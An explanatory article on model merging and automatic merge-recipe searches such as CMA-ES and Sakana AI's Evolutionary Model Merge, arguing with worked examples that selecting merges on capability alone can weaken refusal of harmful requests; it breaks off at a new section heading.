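# Safety of Model Merges Found by Automatic Search

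## Merging models and measuring their safety

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one without further training. A language model consists of a fixed sequence of computations and a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to improve the model's performance. A merge takes the weights or layers of two or more models, called parents, and combines them into a new model. Developers use merging because it requires no training data and little computing power. For example, a developer with one model that answers medical questions well and another that converses well can try to get both abilities in a single model.

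*Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source tool that people have used to make thousands of merges. A short text file lists the parents, the method and the numbers that set how much of each parent goes in. The tool loads the weights piece by piece, so a laptop can run it. As a demonstration, the developers merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. One of the merges scored 36.9% on the medical test MedMCQA, where the parents scored 24.1% and 35.5%. It scored 48.0% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where the parents scored 33.1% and 46.4%. The comparison covered three medical and three general benchmarks, none of which tested whether the merge would refuse a dangerous request.

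An automatic search can also produce a recipe by building many candidate merges, scoring each one and keeping the best. The score usually measures only capability. There is little direct evidence on how this affects safety. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) compared searches that ignore safety with searches that score it, but most other evidence comes from merges with hand-set weights or from ordinary fine-tuning.

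### Why weights can be averaged

Pretraining a language model on a very large body of text produces a base model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers, and shifts the weights a little. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning on example answers usually changes each weight by no more than 0.002. Continued pretraining on large amounts of new text can change weights by around 0.03.

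Averaging two networks that started from different random weights normally produces a network that performs far worse than either. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so units in the same position in the two networks have unrelated roles, and averaging them mixes unrelated features. For a network with L hidden layers of n units each, Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, count (n!)^L arrangements of the weights that compute the same function. Models tuned from the same base avoid this problem because each unit starts in the same role and mostly keeps it. Otherwise, the units of one network can be reordered to match the other's before averaging, an approach that *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes as invasive.

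The technical name for the favourable case is linear mode connectivity. Loss is the error that training tries to reduce. Draw a straight line between the weights of two models and measure the loss at each point along it: if it never rises much above the loss of the worse model, the two are linearly connected and their average should work. Song and Zheng give a bound for the midpoint:

loss(midpoint) − average loss of the two models ≤ (S/8) × (distance between them)²

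S is a limit on how sharply the slope of the loss can change. Halving the distance between two models cuts the possible damage to a quarter, which is why a shared base helps so much. But *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that, on language tasks, models tuned from one base can still end up in a small set of separate low-loss regions. The loss is also measured on particular data, so a flat path for medical questions is no evidence of a flat path for refusals.

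### The task vector and the merge formula

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the notation that most later work uses. A task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it came from, so it records what fine-tuning changed. A merge adds several task vectors to the base:

merged weights = base weights + λ₁ × (task vector 1) + λ₂ × (task vector 2) + …

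Each λ is a merge coefficient. Some methods use one coefficient per parent, others a separate one for each layer.

Take a model with only two weights, and let the base be (1.0, 2.0). Fine-tuning on refusals produces parent A, with weights (1.4, 1.9), and fine-tuning on medicine produces parent B, with weights (0.8, 2.5). The task vectors are (0.4, −0.1) for A and (−0.2, 0.5) for B. With both coefficients at 0.5, the merge is

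(1.0, 2.0) + 0.5 × (0.4, −0.1) + 0.5 × (−0.2, 0.5) = (1.1, 2.2),

which is the plain average of the two parents. If medical scores improve with a coefficient of 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, the merge becomes (0.90, 2.43). The first weight is now below its value in the base, although training for refusal had pushed it up. In a model with billions of weights nobody can see at a glance which behaviour such a reversal affects.

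Coefficients can control a safety property quite directly. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered the toxic share only to 1.8%.

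Studies use different base models. Hammoud and colleagues use one of the parents, a general chat model that already refuses harmful requests. With this base, two parents and the plain formula, raising the expert's coefficient from 0 to 1 moves the merged model's weights in a straight line from the chat model's to the expert's.

### Averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE

Linear averaging takes a weighted mean of the parents' weights. When the parents share a base model, this is the formula above with coefficients that add up to one.

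SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) merges two models along an arc instead of a straight line, because a straight average tends to shrink the weights. Averaging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), a vector of length 0.71, while SLERP gives (0.71, 0.71), which keeps the length at 1. Developers usually apply SLERP layer by layer, and it can merge only two models at a time.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIES, a method for merging parents whose changes cancel each other. TIES discards the small entries of each task vector, chooses the direction (up or down) with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the two-weight example, with no entries discarded for size and an overall scale of 1, it gives (1.4, 2.5), because it drops A's change to the second weight and B's change to the first.

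DARE sets a random share p of each task vector's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p), so that the expected total change stays the same. With p at 0.9, one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size. Another method must then combine the resulting task vectors. When that method is TIES, the pairing is called DARE-TIES.

TIES and DARE both rely on being able to discard most of the changes from fine-tuning. Yadav and colleagues kept only the largest 20% of these changes in models for eleven tasks and saw comparable performance. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% or even 99%, provided that the changes were small to begin with. These results measure performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and text classification. They don't show whether a model would still refuse harmful requests after losing the same changes.

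Another kind of merge, the data-flow merge, leaves the weights unchanged and stacks layers from different parents into a new, often deeper model. The 120-billion-parameter model Goliath is a well-known example.

The gains from default recipes are small. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged public fine-tuned versions of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, up to twelve at a time, and tested the results on sixteen benchmarks. Only the plain formula reliably beat both the base and the best parent, generally by less than one percent on average, while TIES stayed close to the base. These small gains may give developers a reason to search for better coefficients, but the study kept each method's settings fixed, so it doesn't show how much a search could add.

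### Refusal, and how harmless training weakens it

A pretrained base model does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers teach it to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, often followed by training on human preferences. OpenAI has since moved away from flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits, and reports that GPT-5, trained this way, did better than o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Both approaches change the model's weights after pretraining, and merging scales, thins and averages those changes.

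Models can easily lose their tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can unintentionally weaken refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that gave harmful answers to almost none of the harmful requests in a test set. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the share of harmful answers rose to as much as 85.7%. In a comparable experiment, accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples did about as much harm as examples chosen because their effect on the weights conflicted a lot or a little with safety training, so a few unlucky examples probably don't explain the damage.

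Their explanation is that safety training mostly teaches the model to connect recognizing a harmful request to refusing it, and that this connection runs through the last layers. When they read out the damaged models' internal state layer by layer, the signal for refusing was still there, but a stronger signal for complying had overtaken it. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style opening halved the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in audio models. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings chosen for their closeness to harmful ones raised the rate of successful attacks from single digits to as much as 87.12%, though the models could still detect harm.

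For merging, the important result is that the damage was uneven. Someone who checked only the science questions would have seen a mild decline and missed the collapse in refusal.

These experiments concern fine-tuning, and a merge involves no training, but the findings are still relevant because many parents are specialist models that may have lost some of their tendency to refuse harmful requests before they are merged. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) also provides some evidence from merges with hand-set weights. It combines the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their respective base models. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell as the base model's share increased and levelled off near the base model's score, at roughly 43 to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper concludes that any merge of this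 kind is inherently at least as safe as its base. Two models and two tests are limited evidence for "inherently", and a base model without safety training is a low standard for a chatbot.

### Alignment score, attack success rate and over-refusal

Most studies give a model harmful requests and count the unsafe answers. Hammoud and colleagues use 1,733 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers labeled for safety. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, marks each answer safe or unsafe, and the alignment score is the percentage marked safe. The chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 97.9, and the biomedical model OpenBioLLM-8B scores 48.3.

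The attack success rate counts from the other end:

attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ harmful requests put to the model

Guo and colleagues compute it on the HEx-PHI benchmark, with a language model as the judge. With the same prompts and the same judge, the alignment score and the attack success rate would add up to 100%. Prompts and judges differ across studies, so an alignment score of 90 in one paper and an attack success rate of 10% in another may come from models with quite different levels of safety.

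Neither number measures refusal directly. Hammoud and colleagues treat a safe answer as a refusal, but a classifier can also pass an answer that is evasive, off-topic or incoherent, and a bad merge may well produce incoherent text. A model that refuses everything also gets a perfect alignment score, so a careful evaluation measures over-refusal too, which is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to safety training, in which the model learns to react to cues in the wording of the training requests. Some of those cues also appear in harmless requests. For example, the word "kill" can appear in a question about murder or in one about closing a frozen computer program.

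Safety tests also differ in how they choose prompts. A static test uses a fixed list, which makes it easy to run and repeat. An adaptive test changes its prompts in response to the model's answers, as a determined attacker would, so it can find weaknesses that a fixed list misses. These two groups use BeaverTails and HEx-PHI as static tests.

All of these measurements take time, and someone has to decide to make them, whereas selection on capability needs no such decision. Ilharco and colleagues ran an early version of this selection when they looked for task vectors that would improve their models on four text-classification tasks. They found 427 candidate models on a public website, tried each one, kept whichever checkpoint and coefficient scored best on held-out examples, and raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6. The checkpoints' other effects had no influence on the choice. Those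 were small classification models, and the stakes were low. The same procedure now applies to chat models whose safety depends on a fragile set of weight changes. A search that tries hundreds of recipes and keeps the most capable model may choose an unsafe one, because it never measures safety.

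## How an automatic merge search works

An automatic search treats the merge recipe as a list of numbers and looks for the numbers that give the best score. The developer first decides which parts of the recipe may vary, such as each parent's coefficient, and which stay fixed, such as the choice of parents. The possible recipes form the search space. A fitness function gives each candidate merge a score, and an optimizer uses the scores so far to propose the next recipes. When the budget runs out, a selection rule picks one candidate as the final model.

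The optimizer uses only the scores of the merges it has tried so far, and no information about the inside of the model. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) calls this black-box optimization. Ordinary training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. A merge search can skip that calculation because it adjusts few numbers, so it can use scores such as the percentage of questions answered correctly.

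Scoring takes the most compute because each candidate must answer the whole set of test questions, and the compute needed rises quickly as the search space grows. A merge of three parents with one coefficient each has three numbers to set, but if the parents have 32 layers and each layer gets its own coefficients, there are 96.

### One round of CMA-ES

CMA-ES stands for "covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy". It draws candidates from a normal distribution, a bell-shaped cloud of points with a centre m, an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which sets the cloud's shape:

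candidate = m + σ × (random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance C)

Take the two-weight example from the previous section, where parent A was trained to refuse and parent B was trained on medicine. Suppose a developer wants the highest medical score and lets the search set both merge coefficients. The centre starts at (0.5, 0.5), the step size is 1/6, and the two coefficients at first vary independently. Hansen's default number of candidates per round is 4 + 3 ln n, with the second term rounded down, where n is the number of values to set. For n = 2 this gives six candidates. The search builds the six merges and scores them, here with invented results:

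| Candidate | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B | Medical score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 61 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 50 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 58 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 52 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 47 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 57 | 3 |

The new centre is a weighted average of the best half. With six candidates, the default weights are 0.637, 0.285 and 0.078:

new coefficient of A = 0.637 × 0.35 + 0.285 × 0.45 + 0.078 × 0.55 ≈ 0.39

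new coefficient of B = 0.637 × 0.70 + 0.285 × 0.60 + 0.078 × 0.65 ≈ 0.67

Next, the algorithm reshapes the cloud so that steps like the successful ones become more likely:

new C = (1 − c₁ − c₂) × C + c₁ × p pᵀ + c₂ × Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ

Here yᵢ is the step from the old centre to the i-th best candidate, divided by σ, and wᵢ is that candidate's weight. The vector p is a running record of the centre's recent moves. The learning rates c₁ and c₂ are about 0.15 and 0.06 in this example, so each round keeps most of the old shape. The formula omits a term in the default version that makes steps towards the worst candidates less likely. After one round, the variances of the two coefficients change from 1 and 1 to about 0.93 and 1.12, and their covariance falls from 0 to −0.21. The next candidates will therefore tend to combine a low coefficient for A with a high one for B.

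Finally, the algorithm adjusts the step size, σ. If the centre has recently moved in similar directions, its moves add up to a long path, and σ grows so that the search can cover the distance in fewer steps. If the moves cancel out, σ shrinks. In the example, σ rises slightly, from 0.167 to 0.173. The next round begins with six new candidates.

This round moves the merged weights from (1.1, 2.2) to about (1.02, 2.29). The first weight has now lost nearly all of what refusal training added to it, although no score in the table measured refusal.

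Hansen points out that CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates. A lead of 0.1 points has the same effect as a lead of 20, so a candidate with slightly higher medical accuracy can outrank one that refuses far more reliably. The ranking also depends partly on luck. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about five points, so candidates 3 and 6 could easily swap places on another set of questions. The winner of a long search has probably had some luck, so its final score should come from questions that the search never used. The method also doesn't guarantee the best recipe. Hansen notes that step-size control keeps the search from stalling too early but doesn't stop it from settling on a local optimum, a recipe that is better than similar ones but worse than a more distant one.

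### Evolutionary Model Merge

The best-known merge search is Evolutionary Model Merge, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in March 2024. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published an extended version of the paper in January 2025. The team wanted to make a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They chose three parents by hand: Shisa-Gamma, a Japanese chat model, and WizardMath and Abel, two English mathematics models. All three descend from the same base model, Mistral-7B.

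The fitness function was accuracy on 1,069 school mathematics problems, translated into Japanese from the test set of GSM8K, a standard English benchmark. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The researchers could not use GSM8K's training problems because the mathematics parents had been trained on them. They kept another 250 problems, the Japanese part of the benchmark MGSM, for the final test.

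The search used the DARE-TIES merge method and adjusted only six numbers, a coefficient and a density for each of the three parents. Density is the share of a parent's task vector that the merge keeps. Akiba and colleagues also tried separate settings for different groups of layers, but saw no notable improvement. CMA-ES tested 1,000 recipes, and the one with the highest accuracy on the 1,069 problems became the final model. With six numbers, the default formula gives nine candidates per round, so 1,000 recipes take about 111 rounds. This is consistent with the 100 to 150 rounds reported by Sakana AI (2024).

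The table shows accuracy on the 250 test problems and the average score on nine Japanese language tasks:

| Model | Mathematics in Japanese | Japanese language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa-Gamma (parent) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (parent) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (parent) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| DARE-TIES merge, standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Searched weight merge | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Searched data-flow merge | 36.4 | 53.2 |
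| Both searches combined | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The comparison with standard settings is the most informative because the parents and merge method are the same. The search alone added almost 17 points, far more than Hitit and colleagues found for default recipes, though their merges were not aimed at a single new skill. Fine-tuning any one parent on the 1,069 problems gave a score of at most 43.2, and GPT-3.5 scored 50.4.

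WizardMath, one of the parents, solves 83.2% of the English problems in GSM8K. Its low score here came mostly from having to combine mathematics with Japanese, and the search found a recipe that kept enough of both skills. This case suits merging because each parent lacked something that another could supply.

The winning recipe gave the three parents similar coefficients that added up to nearly 2 instead of 1, which amplified the parents' changes to the base model. It also kept a much larger share of Shisa-Gamma's task vector than of the others'. Akiba and colleagues suggest that this parent was trained on Japanese text for much longer, which makes its changes harder to prune. A developer setting the numbers by hand might not have tried this combination.

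The method also worked in other settings. A searched weight merge of two models with 13 billion weights each scored 31.2 on the mathematics test, while its parents scored 13.2 and 8.0. A merge of Shisa-Gamma with the language part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, scored 51.2 on a Japanese image benchmark, compared with 41.1 for LLaVA. However, adding eight irrelevant models to the parents, such as a biomedical one and several for other languages, lowered the mathematics score from 50.0 to 40.8 in a slightly modified version of the search.

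### Searching for a path through the layers

In a data-flow merge, the search determines which layers the input passes through and in what order. With two parents of 32 layers each and a path of up to 60 steps, each step can use any of the 64 layers or none, so there are 65⁶⁰ possible paths, or about 6 × 10¹⁰⁸.

Akiba and colleagues reduced this number by fixing the order in which layers can appear. They listed all the layers of parent A, then all the layers of parent B, and repeated the list three times. This gives 192 positions, each with a number that the search can adjust. The path includes the layer at a position if its number is positive and skips it otherwise. This leaves 2¹⁹² possible paths, about 6 × 10⁵⁷, which is still vast but manageable for an evolutionary search.

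Suppose each parent has only three layers and the list appears twice:

A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3 A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3

If the numbers are positive for the first A1, the first A2, the first B2 and the second A3, the input follows the path A1 → A2 → B2 → A3. The path always starts with A's first layer and ends with A's last layer, so that the layers fit the parts of A that turn text into numbers and back.

Stacking layers in this way creates a mismatch, because B2 received B1's output in its original model and now receives A2's. The search therefore also sets a scaling factor for each jump between layers, which strengthens or weakens the signal before the next layer receives it. With 64 layers, there can be up to 4,096 factors. Setting them all to 1 in an evolved model cut its performance by more than 20 percent. Akiba and colleagues warn that simple scaling doesn't work if one parent has had much longer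 fine-tuning.

CMA-ES ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates, or 12,800 in total. It scored them on batches of 200 problems, and the researchers chose the final model by its accuracy on another 200 set aside. The starting point favoured paths that ran through all of parent A first, since random stacks of layers tend to produce nonsense. This saved time but made the order of the parents matter. In the 13-billion-weight experiment, swapping them changed the score from 12.8 to 23.2.

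The search can remove layers as well as add them. One evolved path left out layer 30 of the mathematics parent, and when the researchers deleted that layer from the parent itself, the parent's score rose from 8.0 to 10. They interpret this to mean that the search finds layers that are redundant or harmful for the task. But the mathematics score is the only test of redundancy, and a layer that contributes little to mathematics may still matter for something else.

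The layer search alone helped much less than the weight search. Combining the two raised the mathematics score from 52.0 to 55.2, but the difference is eight problems out of 250 and could be chance. The average on the Japanese language tasks fell from 70.5 to 66.2.

### What the Sakana evaluation left out

The nine Japanese language tasks cover abilities such as common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension, summarization and judging whether one sentence follows from another. None measures safety, but the results show that a search can improve some skills outside its fitness function and worsen others. The weight merge found by search scored 77.7 on JAQKET, a quiz benchmark, where Shisa-Gamma scored 68.0. On JNLI, which tests inference between sentences, Shisa-Gamma scored 72.1, the weight merge 65.7 and the model from the combined search 50.3.

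Akiba and colleagues write that their study does not cover instruction tuning or alignment, so the models may give factually flawed answers. They also report that some merges produced incoherent responses. In their ethics statement, they write that combining diverse models could lead to "unexpected behaviors or biases" and recommend further checks before wide public use. They did not test whether the parent models or the merges refused harmful requests, so the experiment provides no evidence that the merges are safe or unsafe.

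Sakana AI released several of the models anyway. In the model card for *EvoLLM-JP-A-v1-7B*, a variant made from Shisa-Gamma, Abel and a different mathematics model, Arithmo2, the company calls the model an experimental prototype for research and development, advises against commercial or mission-critical use, and reports no safety tests. The card's sample code includes a system prompt (an instruction that sets the model's general behaviour) describing the assistant in Japanese as helpful, unbiased and uncensored. One sample prompt is weak evidence of how the model handles harmful requests, but this one doesn't encourage refusal.

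By January 2025, developers could run the method in MergeKit and in Optuna Hub, a collection of optimization tools. They have to supply a fitness function, and the easiest one to find is a benchmark of the desired skill.

A merge search can also use a public leaderboard to select models. Akiba and colleagues describe Automerger, an experiment by Maxime Labonne that picked two random models from the top 20 of the Open LLM Leaderboard and merged them with SLERP or DARE-TIES. Successful merges could enter the leaderboard and be used as parents for later merges. Akiba and colleagues predicted that this would produce models overfitted to the leaderboard's benchmarks, which would do well on those tests without being better in general.

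### Cheaper scores and larger search spaces

Sakana's search required a lot of computing power by a hobbyist's standards. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, estimate that its 1,000 trials would take over a month on one high-end consumer graphics card, mostly because the search tests every candidate on every question. Their system, MERGE³, cuts the computation needed for scoring by a factor of 50. It tests each candidate on a small random sample of the questions and predicts its performance on the rest.

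The predictions use item response theory, a statistical method from the design of school and university tests. Each question has a difficulty and a set of abilities that it requires, and each model has a level for each ability. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a·g + b))

where g lists the model's abilities, a lists how much the question draws on each of them, and b is the difficulty. MERGE³ first measures the parents' abilities on the full test. It then assumes that a merge's abilities are a weighted mix of its parents' abilities, so it only has to estimate the mixing weights from the sample. If s is the share of questions that the merge has actually answered, the basic estimate of its accuracy is

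estimated accuracy = s × (accuracy on the sample) + (1 − s) × (average predicted probability on the rest)

For example, suppose a merge answers 20 of 1,000 questions and gets 12 right, and the model predicts 50% accuracy on the other 980. The estimate is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.502, nearly all of which comes from the prediction. A second version of the estimator gives the real answers more weight.

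In tests on five benchmarks, these estimates were closer to the true accuracy than those of standard methods. With 2% of the data, MERGE³ produced merges competitive with those from a full search on Japanese mathematics. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that merging can damage a model in ways that a simple mix of abilities doesn't capture, but argue that this matters less for the successful merges that a search keeps. The shortcut would be riskier for refusal, which can collapse while other abilities barely change.

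MERGE³ can also optimize for several goals at once. It can use NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a varied set of good compromises instead of ranking merges by a single number. One merge dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The merges that no other merge dominates form the Pareto front, and the developer chooses among them. In MERGE³ each goal is performance on a task, but a safety score could also be a goal.

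Most merge methods need someone to divide the weights into fixed groups, such as layers, before the search begins. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes a search that also evolves the boundaries between groups, so it can gradually explore more combinations. The algorithm keeps a population of models that compete for limited resources, as species do in nature. This protects models with unusual strengths from being crowded out by high scorers that resemble each other. An "attraction" score helps choose which models to merge. CMA-ES, by comparison, adjusts the recipe for a fixed set of parents.

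Bayesian optimization tries to find a good recipe with fewer evaluations. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict the scores of untested recipes and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests a recipe that looks either promising or informative. According to Song and Zheng, this approach can match the quality of evolutionary searches with far fewer evaluations, especially when the search only sets continuous merge coefficients.

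*AUTOMERGE* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian optimization to choose the merge method as well as its settings. The system splits a model into blocks wherever the shape of the data passing through it changes. For each block, it chooses one of five methods (including linear averaging, TIES and DARE-TIES), a coefficient and, if the method needs one, a density. It starts with 20 recipes spread evenly over the search space and runs for 200 iterations. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, makes the predictions.

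The fitness function compares the merge's loss on each parent's task with that of the parent:

preservation = parent's loss ÷ merge's loss

A value of 1 means the merge does as well as the parent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two values, which penalizes imbalance. Two values of 0.9 give a score of 0.9, while 1.2 and 0.6 give only 0.8, although the ordinary average is 0.9 in both cases.

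Lu and colleagues tested the system on a code model and a chat model from the Llama 2 family. The splitting rule treated each model as a single block, so the search chose one method and one group of settings for the whole model. The search took about 31 hours. The merge reached 105.3% of the code model's performance on coding and 103.6% of the chat model's performance on a test of instruction following. The best merge with fixed settings had reached 104.7% and 101.1%, so the search added little here. The gains were larger for image classification and simulated driving, where fixed settings worked poorly.

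The instruction-following test consisted of questions on subjects such as biology and economics, and the fitness function did not reward preserving any tendency of the chat model to refuse harmful requests.

The table compares the searches whose fitness functions this section describes. The two rows for Akiba and colleagues cover the Japanese mathematics experiment, whose parent models had 7 billion weights each.

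| System | What the search varies | Optimizer | Fitness function | Safety scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary Model Merge, weights (Akiba and colleagues) | Coefficient and density of each parent | CMA-ES, 1,000 trials | Accuracy on 1,069 Japanese mathematics problems | No |
| Evolutionary Model Merge, layers (Akiba and colleagues) | Which layers the path includes and how strongly to scale the signal between them | CMA-ES, 100 generations of 128 candidates | Accuracy on batches of 200 of the same problems | No |
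| MERGE³ (Mencattini and colleagues) | Settings of a standard merge method, such as TIES | Multi-objective evolutionary algorithm, such as NSGA-II | Estimated accuracy on each task | No |
| AutoMerge (Lu and colleagues) | Merge method, coefficient and density for each block | Bayesian optimization, 200 iterations | Harmonic mean of preservation on the two parents' tasks | No |

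## Why selecting on capability alone can lower safety

None of the fitness functions in the table includes safety, so a search that uses them can lower safety, raise it or leave it unchanged. The outcome depends on how much safety varies among the recipes the search can reach, and on whether the recipes with the best capability scores tend to be safer or less safe than the others.

### The angle between capability and safety

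For fixed parents and a fixed merge method, a merge's capability and safety are both functions of its coefficients. Each function has a gradient, which lists how fast the score rises as each coefficient rises and points in the direction of steepest increase. Suppose a search takes a small step of length d in the direction that raises capability fastest. Then

change in safety ≈ d × (length of the safety gradient) × cos(angle between the two gradients)

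Safety rises along with capability if the angle is below 90 degrees, falls if it is above 90 degrees, and stays about the same if it is exactly 90 degrees.

Suppose a merge has two parents, A, trained to refuse, and B, trained on medicine. Raising A's coefficient by one unit would raise safety by 30 points and lower the medical score by 20. Raising B's by one unit would lower safety by 10 points and raise the medical score by 40. The capability gradient is then (−20, 40) and the safety gradient is (30, −10), so the angle between them is 135 degrees. A step of length 0.1 along the capability gradient raises the medical score by about 4.5 points and lowers safety by about 2.2. If A had also been trained on enough medicine to raise the medical score by 20 points per unit, a step of the same length along the new capability gradient would raise safety by about 0.4 points.

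CMA-ES doesn't calculate gradients, but its candidates drift towards higher scores, so the same reasoning roughly applies. With only one coefficient, the gradients must point in the same direction or in opposite directions. For instance, in a weighted average of a chat model and a medical model, the merge can only move closer to one parent by moving away from the other.

Fine-tuning seems less likely than a merge search to lower safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual argument that safety depends on a small number of directions in a space with billions of dimensions, so a random change to the weights will almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to all of them. This argument is weak for merges because a search moves along a handful of task vectors, and if one of them comes from refusal training, it points in a direction that matters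 for safety.

Measurements of the angle come from fine-tuning. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for the user's task and for safety pointed in conflicting directions in a large fraction of training steps. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports persistent conflict, but a quarter of the training examples in that experiment were harmful.

The formula also only describes small steps. Springer and colleagues assume an idealized model that safety training has brought to a peak, where the safety gradient is zero and the formula predicts no change in any direction. At a peak, the safety loss depends on curvature and grows with the square of the distance moved in a sensitive direction. They prove that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning that starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions bends towards them. The safety loss then grows with the fourth power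 of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the loss by sixteen. Guo and colleagues likewise conclude from their experiments that conflicting gradients are sufficient but not necessary to break refusal.

A merge has no training path, so the fourth-power law doesn't carry over, but a well-trained chat model may still be at a peak in safety. If a search starts there and gradually mixes in an expert, the first small amount could reduce safety very little. Under the square law, the loss grows with the square of the expert's coefficient, so if a coefficient of 0.1 lowers safety by half a point, 0.4 would lower it by eight points. A developer who checked only the merge at 0.1 would get a misleading impression of the one at 0.4.

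### Picking the best of many candidates

A search also compares recipes that lie far apart, and picking the winner has an effect of its own. Suppose that capability and safety are jointly normal across the candidates, with correlation r. Let μ be the average safety score, σ its standard deviation, and z a candidate's capability, measured in standard deviations above the average. Then

safety = μ + r × σ × z + (a random part unrelated to capability)

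Choosing the candidate with the highest z does not favour any particular value of the random part, which averages zero. The expected result is therefore

expected safety of the most capable candidate = μ + r × σ × e(N)

where e(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

As an illustration, not a measurement, take an average safety score of 90, a standard deviation of 6 and a correlation of −0.5. For 100 candidates, e(N) is about 2.51, so the winner's expected safety is 90 − 0.5 × 6 × 2.51, or about 82.5. With a correlation of zero it stays at 90. The table gives the expected safety for other cases:

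| Candidates | e(N) | r = −0.5 | r = 0 | r = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 85.4 | 90 | 94.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 82.5 | 90 | 97.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 80.3 | 90 | 99.7 |

When capability and safety are negatively correlated, selecting the most capable of ten candidates lowers safety by 4.6 points, and expanding the search to 1,000 candidates lowers it by another 5.1. The ten-candidate search therefore causes nearly half the loss of the larger one.

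These figures are averages over many searches, but a developer ends up with one model. Even with no correlation, the winner is effectively a random candidate in terms of safety, so it has about a one in six chance of scoring below 84. With a correlation of −0.5 and 100 candidates, the chance is about three in five.

The formula compares the winner with the average candidate, which may already be less safe than the safest parent. If the chat model in this example scored 98, merging would account for 8 points of the total loss and selection for the other 7.5. Separating the two effects in a real experiment requires safety scores for the parents, the winner, and merges that the search didn't select.

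The real value of r for merges is hard to guess. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that selection pressure favours capability over safety whenever the fitness function leaves safety out, and cites evidence that safety training somewhat reduces reasoning performance. If the same trade-off holds across merge recipes, r is negative. By the paper's calculation, a 1% loss of safety compliance per generation adds up to about 40% after 50 generations. This is relevant when people merge the winners of earlier searches. But the calculation assumes a steady loss in every generation, and a search with r near zero would have no such trend.

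Across existing chat models, general capability has a strong positive correlation with scores on some benchmarks used to measure safety or alignment. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for each model and found a rank correlation of 79% with MT-Bench, which grades answers in conversations, and 62% with Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Both benchmarks mainly measure whether people like the answers. Ren and colleagues also found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would be unrelated to capability.

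Their correlations also come from models of very different sizes from different developers. The correlation could have the opposite sign among merges of the same two or three parents, because these merges differ mainly in how much of each parent they contain. It can also depend on the safety test. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, where the merge coefficients were set by hand, only the toxicity score changed much with the coefficient.

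The example also treats the candidates as independent draws from one fixed distribution. CMA-ES shifts the distribution it samples from after every round, so it can reach recipes that the first round would almost never have produced. The loss or gain in safety could therefore be much larger than in the table.

### Dropped parents, ties and overfitting

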